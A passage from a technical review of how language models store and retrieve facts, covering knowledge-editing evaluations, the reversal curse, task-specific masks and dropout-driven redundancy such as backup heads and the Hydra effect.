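An engineer who wants to correct a false answer may need only a place in the model where edits reliably work. This is less useful to an auditor, because ROME can write "Rome" into a layer even if no one could read "Paris" from it beforehand. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) still describes ROME and MEMIT as strong evidence that local interventions can edit at least some kinds of knowledge. It adds that researchers have concentrated on fact triples because these are the easiest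 to edit and score, so the pattern may not hold for other things that models learn.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Tracing remains a common way to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026) describes an editor that uses it on six versions of three models and selects the neighbouring layers with the largest total effect. *Moir* justifies this choice cautiously, acknowledging that these weights "do not store facts in isolation".

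*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) directly compares choices of layer in Gemma3, a model that processes images and text. Edits at layers chosen by tracing succeeded on the target prompt in 95.22% of cases, and edits at the last three layers in 94.77%. The difference was larger on a finer test of generalisation, 75.01% against 70.90%. Choosing layers separately for each input raised that score slightly, to 76.25%. These results are averages and come from a different editing method, so they don't contradict the finding that tracing fails to predict success for individual facts. They suggest that a poor choice of layer may affect generalisation more than success on the target prompt.

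Newer studies also question how researchers measure success. Evaluators usually supply the earlier words of the correct answer when testing the later ones. If the new answer is "New York", they can supply "New" and check whether the model continues with "York", even if the model would have started with "Boston" on its own. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that this leaks the answer, and instead tests what the model writes freely after 1, 10 or 100 successive edits. *EtCon* (2025) uses a similarly strict test, in which the edited model reasons step by step and a stronger model judges the complete answer.

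A model can also pass a narrow test without adopting the new fact in any deeper sense, a problem that *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) calls "surface compliance". *ChainEdit* (2025) describes the logical consequences of an edit as the hardest kind of ripple effect. According to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), edited models also generally do worse as a question requires more reasoning steps.

The side effects researchers find depend on what they test. Park and Jo used a version of MEMIT on diffusion models and found no observable loss of general ability when they compared scores on six standard benchmarks before and after. But a model could keep its scores on such benchmarks while losing many individual facts. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Edits*, looked for such losses by slightly altering the vectors that represent subjects, which let them test many more points than a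 list of real subjects provides. They found changes in the model's knowledge that the usual tests had missed. Constraining those changes preserved more of the model's knowledge without making the edits less accurate.

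## Whether one store serves every way of asking

After an edit, a model can give the new answer to one question and fail on a closely related one, possibly because the two questions never relied on the same part of the model. A fact is stable if a single internal item supplies it whatever the wording, task or language of the prompt.

Consistent answers are not enough to show that a model has a single store for a fact. The model imagined earlier, with a separate neuron for each wording, could answer "Paris" every time, but if an engineer changed one neuron to "Lyon", the others would still supply "Paris". Inconsistent answers don't rule out a single store either, because a model may have one for the Paris fact and fail to retrieve it when the question is worded unusually.

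### Different wordings

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) tested BERT and several related models with 328 phrasings of 38 relations. It measured consistency as the share of pairs of phrasings that gave the same answer for a fact. If three of four phrasings give "NBC" as the channel that first showed *Seinfeld* and the fourth gives "ABC", three of the six pairs agree, so consistency is 50%. The models scored between 49.8% and 61.1%, even though they only had to choose among the possible answers for each relation. BERT-large, the most consistent, was right about 48.1% of facts in a standard phrasing, but it was right in all phrasings for only 29.5% of facts.

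The study also shows that consistency proves little by itself. A rule that always gives a relation's most common answer is perfectly consistent and right 23.1% of the time, even though it uses no information about the subject.

Wording still affects individual answers in more recent models. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, up to GPT-4.1, on factual and mathematical questions, each in several wordings checked for identical meaning. Average accuracy typically changed by no more than five points, but for up to 23% of questions, the result for the original wording differed from the most common result across the paraphrases.

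Some of these changes don't involve a right answer, because the factual tests also had a grade for declining to answer. On one of them, GPT-3.5 had a mismatch rate of 21.8%. It was right on 9.1% of the original questions and on 6.8% by majority vote, so changes to or from a right answer can account for at most 15.9 points. The remaining 5.9 or more must be switches between a wrong answer and no answer, which are little evidence of how the model stores a fact.

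*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) compared questions close to Wikipedia's wording with more natural ones and found no significant effect of phrasing in 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. The two findings are compatible because this paper compared whole distributions of scores, in which higher scores on some facts in a new wording can offset lower scores on others.

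### The reversal curse

A database row linking France to Paris is enough to answer both "What is the capital of France?" and "Which country has Paris as its capital?" Language models often learn a fact in only one direction. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 further on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, all with the name and description in the same order.

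When the question followed the training order, the largest model scored 50.0% on facts that began with the name and 96.7% on facts that began with the description. When the question reversed that order, it scored 0.0% and 0.1%, and the correct name was no more probable than a random one. The models could reverse a fact given in the prompt, so the difficulty was in using information stored in the weights during training.

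The effect was weaker for real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son when given her name. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often such facts appeared in each order in GPT-4's training text, so Berglund and colleagues treat this result as tentative.

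Much of the gap has closed in stronger models, at least for facts from Wikipedia. Calderon and colleagues tested 2,150 such facts, first checking which ones each model could complete in their original context. On the facts it could complete, GPT-5 answered 82.9% of questions in the original direction and 74% in reverse. When it could reason before answering, the difference shrank from 9 points to 2. But GPT-5's training data may have included many of these facts in both orders. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) reports a controlled experiment with new facts, in which ordinary next-token training still left reverse accuracy near zero.

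They also tried two training methods that hide parts of a sentence and make the model restore them. On invented celebrities, these raised reverse accuracy to 45.0% and 86.4%. When the hidden parts never included the answer to the reverse question, accuracy fell to 0%. The models apparently needed training in the reverse direction, which suggests that they learned it as a second entry.

Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for the two entries in the MLP activations that lead to each answer. The activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a linear probe found no distinctive relation between them. This is weaker evidence than the training experiment provides, because activations that produce "Daphne Barrington" should differ from those that produce a film title even if both depend on one store earlier in the computation.

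Correct reverse answers don't require a second entry either. In *Distilling Directional Verification*, Seo, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied models with 7 to 8 billion weights that could rarely name a child when given the parent. For each parent, they listed 64 possible children and measured the probability the models gave the parent's name after "[child]'s parent is". Choosing the highest-scoring child gave the right answer for 87.9% of parents when the wrong names were chosen at random. Scoring each child's name given the parent's name was right for at most 74.6%. The models' knowledge of children's parents was therefore usually enough to answer the reverse question, given a list to search.

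Calderon and colleagues found that none of their 13 models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones in multiple-choice form. They conclude that the models have the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one. But a model with no reverse association could also answer correctly by checking each option in the direction it learned.

### Producing an answer and recognising it

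The difference between recalling an answer and recognising it also appears without any reversal. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught 150 invented facts to models of two sizes from each of four families, using text that only stated the facts. The models learned to tell true statements from false ones before they could produce the answers. When training continued on unrelated facts, recall collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

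Newer commercial models have the same gap between recalling and verifying facts with moderate coverage. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the correct final score 50% of the time. It accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected an incorrect one 88% of the time.

A single weak association could explain why a model recognises a fact that it fails to produce, so this gap doesn't show that the model keeps separate stores for the two tasks. Suppose the logit of "Paris" is 3 higher than the logit of each of 999 other cities. If the model has to name one of these cities, "Paris" gets a probability of only 2%, because the small probabilities of the other cities add up. Its probability rises to 95% if the model only has to choose between Paris and one other city.

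Davidson and colleagues then replaced each answer in the training text with a new one. The models began to produce the new answer and almost stopped producing the old one, but they accepted both as true. One store can account for this too. If training raises "Lyon" to 10 above the other cities and leaves "Paris" at 3 above them, the model names Lyon 96% of the time, and Paris still scores higher than a randomly chosen city. Unlike a database record, such a store would have no single slot for France's capital where a new entry overwrites the old one.

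### Learning a fact for one task at a time

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, offer the most direct evidence on whether tasks share a store. They used 230 facts, 46 for each of five relations: countries' capitals, countries' official languages, landmarks' countries, companies' headquarters and musicians' instruments. They put each fact to the model in six formats:

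- completing a sentence;
- filling in a blank;
- answering an open question;
- choosing the right answer from four;
- choosing the wrong answer from two;
- judging whether a statement is true.

First they looked at when each fact appeared during training, using 105 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B. A fact counted as present on a task once the average probability of its answer over ten wordings, rescaled so that guessing scores 0, exceeded 0.6. A task counted as learned once 25% of the facts had reached that level. If all tasks draw on one store, a fact that the model can already use on one task should be available on any other task it has learned. Elhelo and colleagues write this prediction as

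E(f, t) ≤ max(E(f, t̄), E(·, t)),

where E(f, t) is the training step at which fact f appears on task t, E(f, t̄) is the step at which it first appears on any other task, and E(·, t) is the step at which the model learns task t.

OLMo-3-7B learned four-way multiple choice at about step 99,000. Suppose it could fill in "Paris" as the capital of France from step 80,000. It should then choose Paris correctly in multiple choice by about step 99,000, the later of the two steps. If it first does so at step 200,000, the prediction has failed.

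The 230 facts and six tasks made 1,380 pairs of a fact and a task. Elhelo and colleagues left out 349 that could not test the prediction, for example because the fact had first appeared on that very task. In 47.9% of the remaining 1,031 pairs, the fact did not appear on the new task when predicted. For a 32-billion-weight model, the prediction failed in 50.3% of 1,074 pairs. Requiring a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.6 hardly changed the failure rate for the smaller model, but lowered it to 33.5% for the larger one.

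These failure rates are high, but the prediction depends on more than a shared store. A task can count as learned while the model still fails on up to three quarters of its facts. A model just starting to handle multiple choice may fail a question about Paris because it hasn't yet mastered the format.

Some tasks also demand a stronger association than others. When the model could already use a fact to complete a sentence, it got that fact right on other tasks in time in 62% to 94% of cases. When it had first got a fact right in one of the two multiple-choice formats, the range was only 3% to 42%, excluding true-or-false judgements. One store with associations of different strengths would produce this kind of asymmetry, but it explains less well why the model got facts learned through filling in blanks right on some other tasks in time in only 40% of cases.

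#### Whether facts and tasks have separate effects

Elhelo and colleagues also ran a statistical test. They reasoned that if the model had one store, the log-probability of a right answer should equal an effect of the fact plus an effect of the task. The data clearly contradicted this. In the final 7B model, particular combinations of fact and task explained 23% of the variance, compared with 35% for facts alone and 3% for tasks alone. Most of the rest came from differences in wording.

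However, a single store could fail this test as well, because probabilities can't rise above 1. Suppose the store holds Paris strongly and N'Djamena, the capital of Chad, weakly. On an easy task their logits against all other answers are 8 and 1, and a harder task lowers both by 3. The probability of "Paris" barely changes, from 0.9997 to 0.993 (a fall of less than 0.01 in log-probability), while that of "N'Djamena" drops from 0.73 to 0.12 (a fall of 1.8). The two facts differ greatly on the scale that the test uses, even though the harder task affected them equally inside the model.

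### Masks for one fact and one task

The behavioural results therefore leave a shared store possible, and Elhelo and colleagues then searched for one inside the models. They adapted a method that Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023) had used on versions of GPT-2 in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*. The method trains a mask, which marks each component as kept or removed, to suppress chosen facts while sparing others. In GPT-2 small, removing the selected weights, about 1.4% of those in the upper layers, raised perplexity on the target facts by an average of 591, compared with 24 when the same number of weights were removed at random.

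Elhelo and colleagues trained a separate mask for each combination of a fact and a task, such as the Paris fact and open questions. Their masks select MLP neurons and attention heads. Training minimises

L = L(necessity) + L(sufficiency) + L(specificity) + β·L(sparsity),

where β is normally 10. For the Paris fact and open questions, the terms work as follows:

1. Necessity: when the selected components are set to zero, the probability of "Paris" should fall to the level of guessing. The loss is the squared distance from that level, which is 0 for open questions and 0.25 for a choice among four.
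2. Sufficiency: the prompt has "xx" in place of "France", and the selected components receive the activations they had on the original prompt. The probability of "Paris" should return to its original value.
3. Specificity: removing the components should not change the answers to open questions about other countries or the answers about Paris on other tasks. Restoring their activations should not bring back those other answers when their subjects are hidden.
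4. Sparsity: the mask should select as few components as possible.

If a mask lowers the probability of "Paris" on the open question from 0.90 to 0.20, the necessity loss is 0.20², or 0.04. If the mask also lowers the probability on multiple choice from 0.95 to 0.75, the specificity loss grows by 0.04. Training therefore favours components that matter for only one of the two tasks.

Elhelo and colleagues found such components in four models with 7 to 27 billion weights. In their representative example, official languages in OLMo-2-7B, removing the components for one fact and one task lowered accuracy on that combination by 29% to 89% on average, depending on the task. Accuracy for the same fact on other tasks, and for other facts on the same task, changed by at most 8%. Restoring the activations recovered 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost by hiding the subject. In the 27-billion-weight model,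 tested on capitals and languages, removing the components lowered accuracy by 10% to 93% on the targeted combination and by at most 2% elsewhere.

For the Paris fact, a mask that worked as intended on open questions would have these effects:

| Prompt | Answer after ablation |
|---|---|
| What is the capital city of France? | Usually wrong |
| The capital city of France is ___. | Paris |
| Choose the capital of France: Paris, Hanoi, Brasília or Sofia | Paris |
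| True or false: the capital city of France is Paris | True |
| What is the capital city of Germany? | Berlin |

An auditor who asked only the open question might conclude the model had lost the fact. Asking the model to reason first could also recover it. On questions about which country a landmark is in, removing the components found for a task from Gemma-2-9B lowered accuracy on that task by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by 12% to 30% when it reasoned step by step. Reasoning also made the model more sensitive to the removal of components found for other tasks, which suggests it uses the components of several tasks to retrieve a fact when it reasons.

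### Do separate masks mean separate stores?

Elhelo and colleagues conclude that models encode the same fact separately for different tasks, but their search could give the same result if the model stored the fact only once. Suppose one group of neurons links France to Paris for every task, and each task has its own connector that passes information about France to that group. Removing the shared neurons would harm the Paris fact on all tasks, so the specificity loss would penalise it. Removing the open-question connector would harm only open questions, and the same would hold for the other tasks, so the search would find a different connector for each task and miss the shared neurons.

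The researchers measured each mask's effects on wordings and other facts that they had kept out of training. The results show that the masks aren't tied to particular sentences, but a connector would also pass this test. The specificity loss covered every task they later checked for side effects, so the lack of damage to those tasks is partly a result of that training.

The original search did not allow the masks for one fact to share components. When the search was repeated without this rule, the masks still overlapped very little. On average, 5% of the neurons in two tasks' combined masks were in both masks, compared with 0.4% for random sets of neurons. The rule therefore didn't create the separation, but the repeated search still used the specificity loss, which may have contributed to it.

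Their main argument is that if a mask had removed a task's general machinery for reading out facts, the model should have done worse on all facts in that task. Removing a shared store should have made it worse on the targeted fact in all tasks. Neither happened, so they conclude that whatever the mask removed must depend on both the fact and the task. They add that any readout machinery this specific already encodes which fact it serves, so distinguishing it from storage makes no difference.

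Whether tasks share one store matters for a simple correspondence between a model's beliefs and its internals. A connector may encode that a question is about France without containing anything about Paris, much as an entity cell helps identify a subject. By rewriting the shared neurons, an engineer could change the answer on every task at once, which would be impossible if each task had its own store.

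The sufficiency test doesn't distinguish the two cases either. It hides the word "France" and leaves the rest of the question in place. Components that only pass the country's identity to later layers could restore the answer "Paris", as long as those layers can still look up the capital.

#### How much two masks for the same task would overlap

Low overlap between tasks is informative only if two masks for the same task would overlap more. Bayazit and colleagues trained masks several times on the same facts, from different random starts. Masks over individual weights shared only 3% to 4% of their combined weights, and masks over neurons shared 34% to 44%. Removing the weights from three such masks together raised perplexity on the target facts by about 1,984, compared with 379 for a single mask. Each mask evidently covered only part of what supported the facts.

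An overlap of 5% between tasks would be good evidence of separation by task if repeated masks for Paris and open questions also shared about 40% of their neurons. But if repeated masks shared only 5%, the difference in task would not explain the low overlap. The figures from GPT-2 can't serve as the baseline, because those masks covered groups of facts and used a different loss, and the neuron masks also harmed other knowledge. Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established how many sets of components support a fact within a single task.

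A better test would look for a shared store directly. Researchers could train one mask to stop the model from recalling the Paris fact on four tasks while leaving the Berlin fact intact, then apply the same mask to a fifth task not used in training. If the model also got the fifth task wrong, the tasks would probably share a component. If it still answered correctly, separate stores would become much more plausible.

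Even the existing masks vary in how well they isolate their tasks. Elhelo and colleagues scored how far each mask fell short of breaking its target without side effects, where 0 is ideal. The average was 0.11 for tasks that require producing an answer and 0.21 for tasks that require recognising one, so recognition seems to share more components with other tasks. The masks are good evidence that models use different components to reach a fact depending on the task, but only weak evidence that they store the fact more than once.

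### Different languages

It is also largely unknown whether languages share stored facts, according to Elhelo and colleagues. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (Blum and colleagues, 2025), which they cite, showed that models can develop either one representation of a fact for all languages or a separate one for each.

Evidence from ordinary training suggests that languages share facts only to a limited extent. According to Elhelo and colleagues, Yihong Liu and colleagues (2025) tracked factual recall in several languages during the training of OLMo-7B and found that it depended mostly on how often a fact occurred in the training text, and less on transfer from other languages. If all languages drew freely on one store, a fact that was common in English should also have become available in languages that rarely mention it.

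Poor transfer between languages could still come from trouble reaching a shared fact. To answer in Italian that the capital of France is "Parigi", a model has to understand the Italian question and choose the Italian name, even if it stores the link between France and Paris only once. The entity cell that responded to "Paris" in several languages in Qwen2.5-7B shows that a model can use the same cell to recognize a subject across languages, but not that it uses the same stored facts about that subject.

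## Dropout as a cause of redundancy

When Bayazit and colleagues trained masks on the same facts from different random starts, the masks selected largely different weights of GPT-2. Several parts of a network can apparently help to supply one fact. Dropout is an obvious possible cause, because it trains a network to work with some of its activations missing. If dropout is the cause, engineers could avoid redundancy by training without it. If models trained without dropout are also redundant, a simple correspondence between beliefs and internals is in doubt for every model.

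### What dropout does

PyTorch's *Dropout* page, part of the manual for a widely used programming library, gives the standard definition. During training, dropout sets each number in a list of activations to zero with probability p, independently of the others and with a new random draw on every run. It divides the numbers that survive by 1 − p. An activation x therefore becomes

x̃ = m · x / (1 − p),

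where m is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. After training, dropout does nothing.

With p = 0.1, dropout sets an activation of 9 to 0 in one run out of ten and rescales it to 10 in the other nine, so its average is still 9. Without the rescaling, the average during training would be 8.1, and later layers would receive stronger inputs when the model is used after training than they did during training.

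Dropout is meant to stop neurons from relying on particular other neurons. Suppose one neuron promotes "Paris" too strongly and a second neuron only corrects the excess. Whenever dropout removes the first, the second suppresses "Paris" even though there is no excess to correct. Training with dropout therefore favours neurons that are useful regardless of which others are active.

### Copying and spreading

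A network can protect the Paris fact from dropout in two ways, and only one of them involves storing the fact more than once.

The network could store several full copies of a fact. Suppose each copy depends on one activation, and the model answers "Paris" as long as at least one copy survives dropout. With p = 0.1, a single copy is lost in 10% of forward passes during training. Two independent copies are both lost in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of passes, and all three of three copies in 0.1%. The second copy reduces failures by nine percentage points and the third by less than one, so adding more copies soon brings little benefit.

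Alternatively, the network could spread one signal thinly. Suppose a signal of strength a consists of n equal shares of a/n, each on its own coordinate (one number in the vector), and a later layer adds them up. Under dropout, a share becomes either 0 or a/(n(1 − p)), so its variance is

(a/n)² · p(1 − p)/(1 − p)² = a²p / ((1 − p)n²).

The coordinates drop out independently, so the variance of the total is n times this:

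Var = a²p / ((1 − p)n).

For a = 9 and p = 0.1, the variance is 9/n. The standard deviation is 3 with one coordinate, 1 with nine and 0.3 with a hundred. With one coordinate the layer receives either 0 or 10, but with a hundred it nearly always receives a value between 8 and 10.

Copying a fact in full and spreading it across many parts both make the model robust, and both hide the fact from an experimenter who ablates one small part at a time. One full copy is enough to produce the answer, while one of a hundred equal shares provides only 1% of the signal. Copying therefore violates the requirement that the model hold the fact once, whereas spreading only makes the fact harder to localise.

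Whether two components look like copies or shares depends on how much of their combined signal the model needs to produce the answer. Suppose each adds 5 to the logit of "Paris" relative to "Rome". If nothing else favours either city, removing one component leaves "Paris" ahead by 5, so the two look like copies. If the rest of the prompt gives "Rome" a lead of 7, the model needs both components to answer "Paris", so they look like shares.

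#### What the theory predicts

The mathematics of simple networks favours spreading. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, analysed a network with one output, a squared-error loss and dropout on its last hidden layer. They proved that the expected loss under dropout equals the ordinary loss plus a penalty. If p is the probability of dropping a neuron (they use the letter for the probability of keeping one), the penalty for each training example is

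p / (2(1 − p)) · Σ cⱼ²,

where cⱼ is what neuron j contributes to the output. This is half the variance that dropout causes, because their loss is half the squared error.

If the right output is 9 and p = 0.1, the penalty is 81/18 = 4.5 when one neuron contributes the whole output, but only 0.5 when nine neurons contribute 1 each. Two full copies contributing 9 each would produce 18, which is wrong, so a second neuron is useful in this network only if it takes over part of the first one's share. *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout* (2018) reaches a related result for linear networks with one hidden layer, which can be optimal under dropout only if every hidden unit has the same product of incoming and outgoing weight sizes. Any such network can be equalised in this way without changing the function it computes, so equalising it doesn't reduce accuracy.

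Neurons that share a signal can be near duplicates. Zhang and Xu found that dropout makes the input weights of many neurons line up in a few common directions, which they call condensation. They trained a network with many hidden neurons to imitate a network with only one. The neurons' input weights pointed in two directions with dropout but showed no such pattern without it. Another small network was trained on only two examples at a time, and the noise this added did not produce condensation, so the effect is not a general result of noisy training.

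For the Paris fact, condensation could mean that a hundred neurons all activate for "France together with capital" and each add a hundredth of the push towards "Paris". Ablating one would barely change the output, but an auditor who looked for the shared pattern could find them all. It is uncertain whether this happens in language models, because the proof covers dropout in one layer and a different loss, although the experiments also found condensation in an image classifier.

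### Where BERT and GPT-2 applied dropout

Dropout can cause a network to duplicate neurons or heads only if it disables them. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists two main dropout rates for BERT, one for hidden layers and one for attention weights, both 0.1.

BERT applies the first form of dropout to the outputs of its attention and MLP layers, just before they join the residual stream. An MLP layer's output has 768 coordinates, and about 77 of them became zero at each position during training. The layer's 3,072 neurons all stayed on, but each lost about a tenth of the entries in its output vector. This favors representing "Paris" across many coordinates. A single neuron can do that, because its output vector has an entry for every coordinate, so this form of dropout is compatible with storing a fact in one neuron.

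The second rate applies to the weights an attention head uses to combine information from different positions. According to a comment in the BERT code of the software library MindNLP, this drops "entire tokens to attend to". In one run, a head at the end of "The capital of France is" might be unable to use "France" while the other heads still can. If that head takes nearly all its information from "France", it contributes almost nothing useful in that run. As with copies, one such head fails in 10% of runs, and two independent heads both fail in 1%.

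The usual implementation of GPT-2 applies dropout in the same places and at the same rate. In both models, it is therefore clearer that dropout favors redundancy among attention heads than among MLP neurons, although dropout never switches off a whole head.

### Christiano's extrapolation

Removing BERT's knowledge neurons for one fact lowered the probability of other correct answers by 0.4%. Paul Christiano doubted how specific the neurons were, because this loss seemed too large for random neurons. The neurons removed were about 0.02% of the total, and he extrapolated to dropout, which removes 10% of MLP neurons during training, or 500 times as many. If each further 0.02% did the same damage, the probability of a correct answer would fall by a factor of 50, yet a model trained with 10% dropout should still work reasonably well.

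The factor of 50 is too high. Compounding a loss of 0.4% over 500 steps gives

0.996⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.135,

which is a fall by a factor of about seven. A fiftyfold fall would require a loss of nearly 0.8% at each step. The result is sensitive to rounding, because Christiano also described the neurons as roughly six out of 40,000, or 0.015%. That would mean 667 steps and a fall by a factor of about 14.

The argument still holds after this correction, since even a sevenfold fall would lower a probability of 0.60 to about 0.08. The argument's premise about training is a bigger problem. BERT's dropout removed coordinates of the MLP layers' outputs and left the neurons on, so its training doesn't guarantee that it would work with a tenth of its neurons missing. The damage from successive removals might also grow faster or slower than compounding implies.

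The part of Christiano's point that still stands is that the experiment needs a control. Researchers could remove the same number of random neurons and measure the effect on the same unrelated facts. If the loss were far below 0.4%, the knowledge neurons would have wider roles than their name suggests. If it were about 0.4%, the original figure would be weak evidence about those neurons in particular.

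### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-known claim that dropout creates redundant components comes from a study of a task that requires no stored facts. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small finishes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model has to find the name that isn't repeated, "Mary". On average, its logit for the right name was 3.56 higher than for the other name, and it preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

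Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Three of these, the "name movers", attend from the end of the sentence to "Mary" and copy the name into the output. To check whether they had missed any name movers, they knocked out all three at once by replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name to copy but keeps what the sentences have in common.

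The knockout reduced the logit difference by only 5%, or less than 0.2 from the full model's 3.56. Other heads had begun to supply the name, and the eight with the strongest direct influence after the knockout are called backup name movers.

Before the knockout, four of these heads behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one attended more to the first "John", and the last seemed to track the subjects of clauses. The researchers thought training was unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, and that redundancy was more likely to appear when an experiment covers only a small part of what the model does. For example, a head that tracks subjects can have its own role in most text and still stand in for a name mover in these sentences.

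Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout had trained the model to be robust to parts that don't work, and asked for more research into the cause. Dropout on attention weights makes this plausible. The name movers gave the right name 59% of their attention on average, so if dropout deleted that weight, they would lose much of what they had to copy. But a second set of heads that always copied the name would provide the same protection, so the hypothesis doesn't yet explain why the backup heads contribute so much more when the name movers fail.

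### The Hydra effect

If the backup heads exist because of dropout, a model trained without dropout shouldn't compensate for missing parts. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a 32-layer model with 7 billion weights from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Its training used no form of dropout, not even methods that skip whole layers at random. The test used 1,209 factual-recall prompts from CounterFact, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played.

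The researchers ablated one layer at a time at the last token of the prompt. They replaced the layer's output with its output on each of 15 other prompts in turn, and averaged the effect on the logit of the answer that the intact model ranked first.

#### Direct effect, total effect and compensation

Three quantities describe the result of an ablation:

- The direct effect is the change in the answer's logit if the ablated layer's output changes but every other layer's output stays as it was.
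- The total effect is the change when later layers are free to respond.
- Compensation is the sum of the changes in what those later layers add to the logit.

With the final rescaling of the residual stream held fixed, they satisfy

total effect = direct effect + compensation.

Suppose an attention layer normally adds 4 to the logit of "baseball". Removing that contribution has a direct effect of −4. If later layers then add 2.8 more than before, the total effect is −1.2, so they have offset 70% of the reduction.

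McGrath and colleagues expected total effects to be at least as large as direct ones, because removing a layer could also disrupt the layers that depend on it. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct one. At the middle layers, compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit. In one example, when they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named the effect after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

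These results show that compensation doesn't require dropout. Dropout might still make compensation stronger, but the experiment couldn't test this because it didn't include a Chinchilla model trained with dropout.

#### Compensation without a second copy

Some of the compensation came from late MLP layers, which often lower the logit of the top-ranked token in the intact model. When an attention layer promoted that token less, these MLP layers also suppressed it less.

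The paper uses a toy model to separate the two mechanisms. The model's output y is the sum of a component x, which is normally 5, and a later response f.

| Mechanism | f when x = 5 | y when x = 5 | f when x = 0 | y when x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Removing x leaves y unchanged in both rows, but another component supplies the missing 5 only in the second. In the baseball example, 1.6 of the 2.8 might come from an attention layer that contributes more and 1.2 from MLP layers that subtract less. The MLP layers' share of the response grew with depth. At layer 23, compensation accounted for 92% of the variance in how later layers changed, and almost all of that compensation came from weaker suppression.

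Even the response of the attention layers doesn't imply that the model stores a fact twice. The experiments ablated layers at the last token, where attention collects an answer from the subject. When layer 18 fails to fetch "baseball" from "Honus Wagner", layer 20 may fetch it from the same vector, which would mean the model has two ways to read one stored association. An experimenter could investigate this by also ablating the layers that enrich the subject's vector.

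#### Natural dropout

McGrath and colleagues found it puzzling that a model would learn to repair itself, since no one ablates its layers in normal use and the ability seems to use up weights that could do something else. They suggested that it might be useful during training. If gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, occasionally breaks a component, the effect is a kind of "natural dropout", and a network that can work around the broken part performs better.

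This could happen because each training step changes many weights at once. A change that improves recall of the euro might temporarily damage a head that helps recall Paris. The researchers stress that this is a conjecture and mention superposition as another possible explanation. One test would be to save a model frequently during training, look for components that stop working for a while, and check whether compensation grows afterwards.

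### Informal tests on GPT-Neo

Another comparison is with a version of GPT-Neo that is the same size as GPT-2 small but was trained without dropout. The online post *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo* examines how this model completes the sentences about Mary and John. In the discussion of the post, one participant says that GPT-Neo also seems to have some backup heads, and finds this surprising because dropout is the intuitive explanation for them.

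Another participant, who would not have expected backup heads in a model without dropout, suggests two other explanations. The backup heads might mainly do other things and happen to help with this task, which would fit the varied behaviour of the backup heads in GPT-2. Alternatively, heads in different layers might work together, which would make each head's role hard to interpret on its own.

In another informal experiment, a researcher gave GPT-Neo ten random tokens followed by the same ten again. During the repeat, four heads in layer 6 attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time, which is how a model can continue a repeated sequence. Removing one of these heads made the model's predictions worse, while removing the other three improved them. But after the first head was removed, removing the other three also made the predictions worse.

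The researcher had the impression that compensation also occurs without dropout, but to a lesser extent. This is weak evidence about dropout's effect, because GPT-Neo and GPT-2 also differ in training text and architecture.

### Models that differ only in dropout

A fair test needs two models whose training differed only in dropout. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained versions of BERT and Pythia with dropout, with dropout only early in training, and without dropout. The models trained without dropout did best on every measure: prediction loss for both kinds of model, grammar for Pythia and question answering for BERT.

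They then tested how easily they could edit facts in the BERT models. They reasoned that dropout should encourage several distributed representations of the same information, which might also explain why models answer inconsistently when the wording changes. They edited the models with MEND, which uses a second network to compute weight changes from gradients, and with ReFT, which leaves the weights unchanged and learns a change to the activations. MEND worked better on the models trained without dropout, while ReFT worked about equally well on models trained with or without dropout.

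Extra copies of facts produced by dropout would explain this pattern. A change to some weights might miss a copy elsewhere, while a change to the activations can override the combined output of several copies. But the pattern would also appear if dropout had spread each fact over more weights without duplicating it, or had made the gradients less useful to MEND. The models without dropout were also more capable in general, which could have made them easier to edit. And the experiments with ROME showed that how well an edit works is poor evidence of where or how a model stores a fact.

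#### Unused directions in Pythia

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared two versions of Pythia with 160 million weights that differed only in whether training applied dropout to the residual stream. The paper examined the singular values of the output table, the matrix that turns the final vector into logits. Each singular value measures how strongly the logits respond when the vector moves along one of a set of perpendicular directions. If a singular value is close to zero, the vector can move far in that direction with almost no effect on the answer.

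A table for two cities and a stream with two coordinates shows how redundancy can create such a direction. Suppose the logits are

Paris = x₁ + x₂, Rome = −x₁ − x₂.

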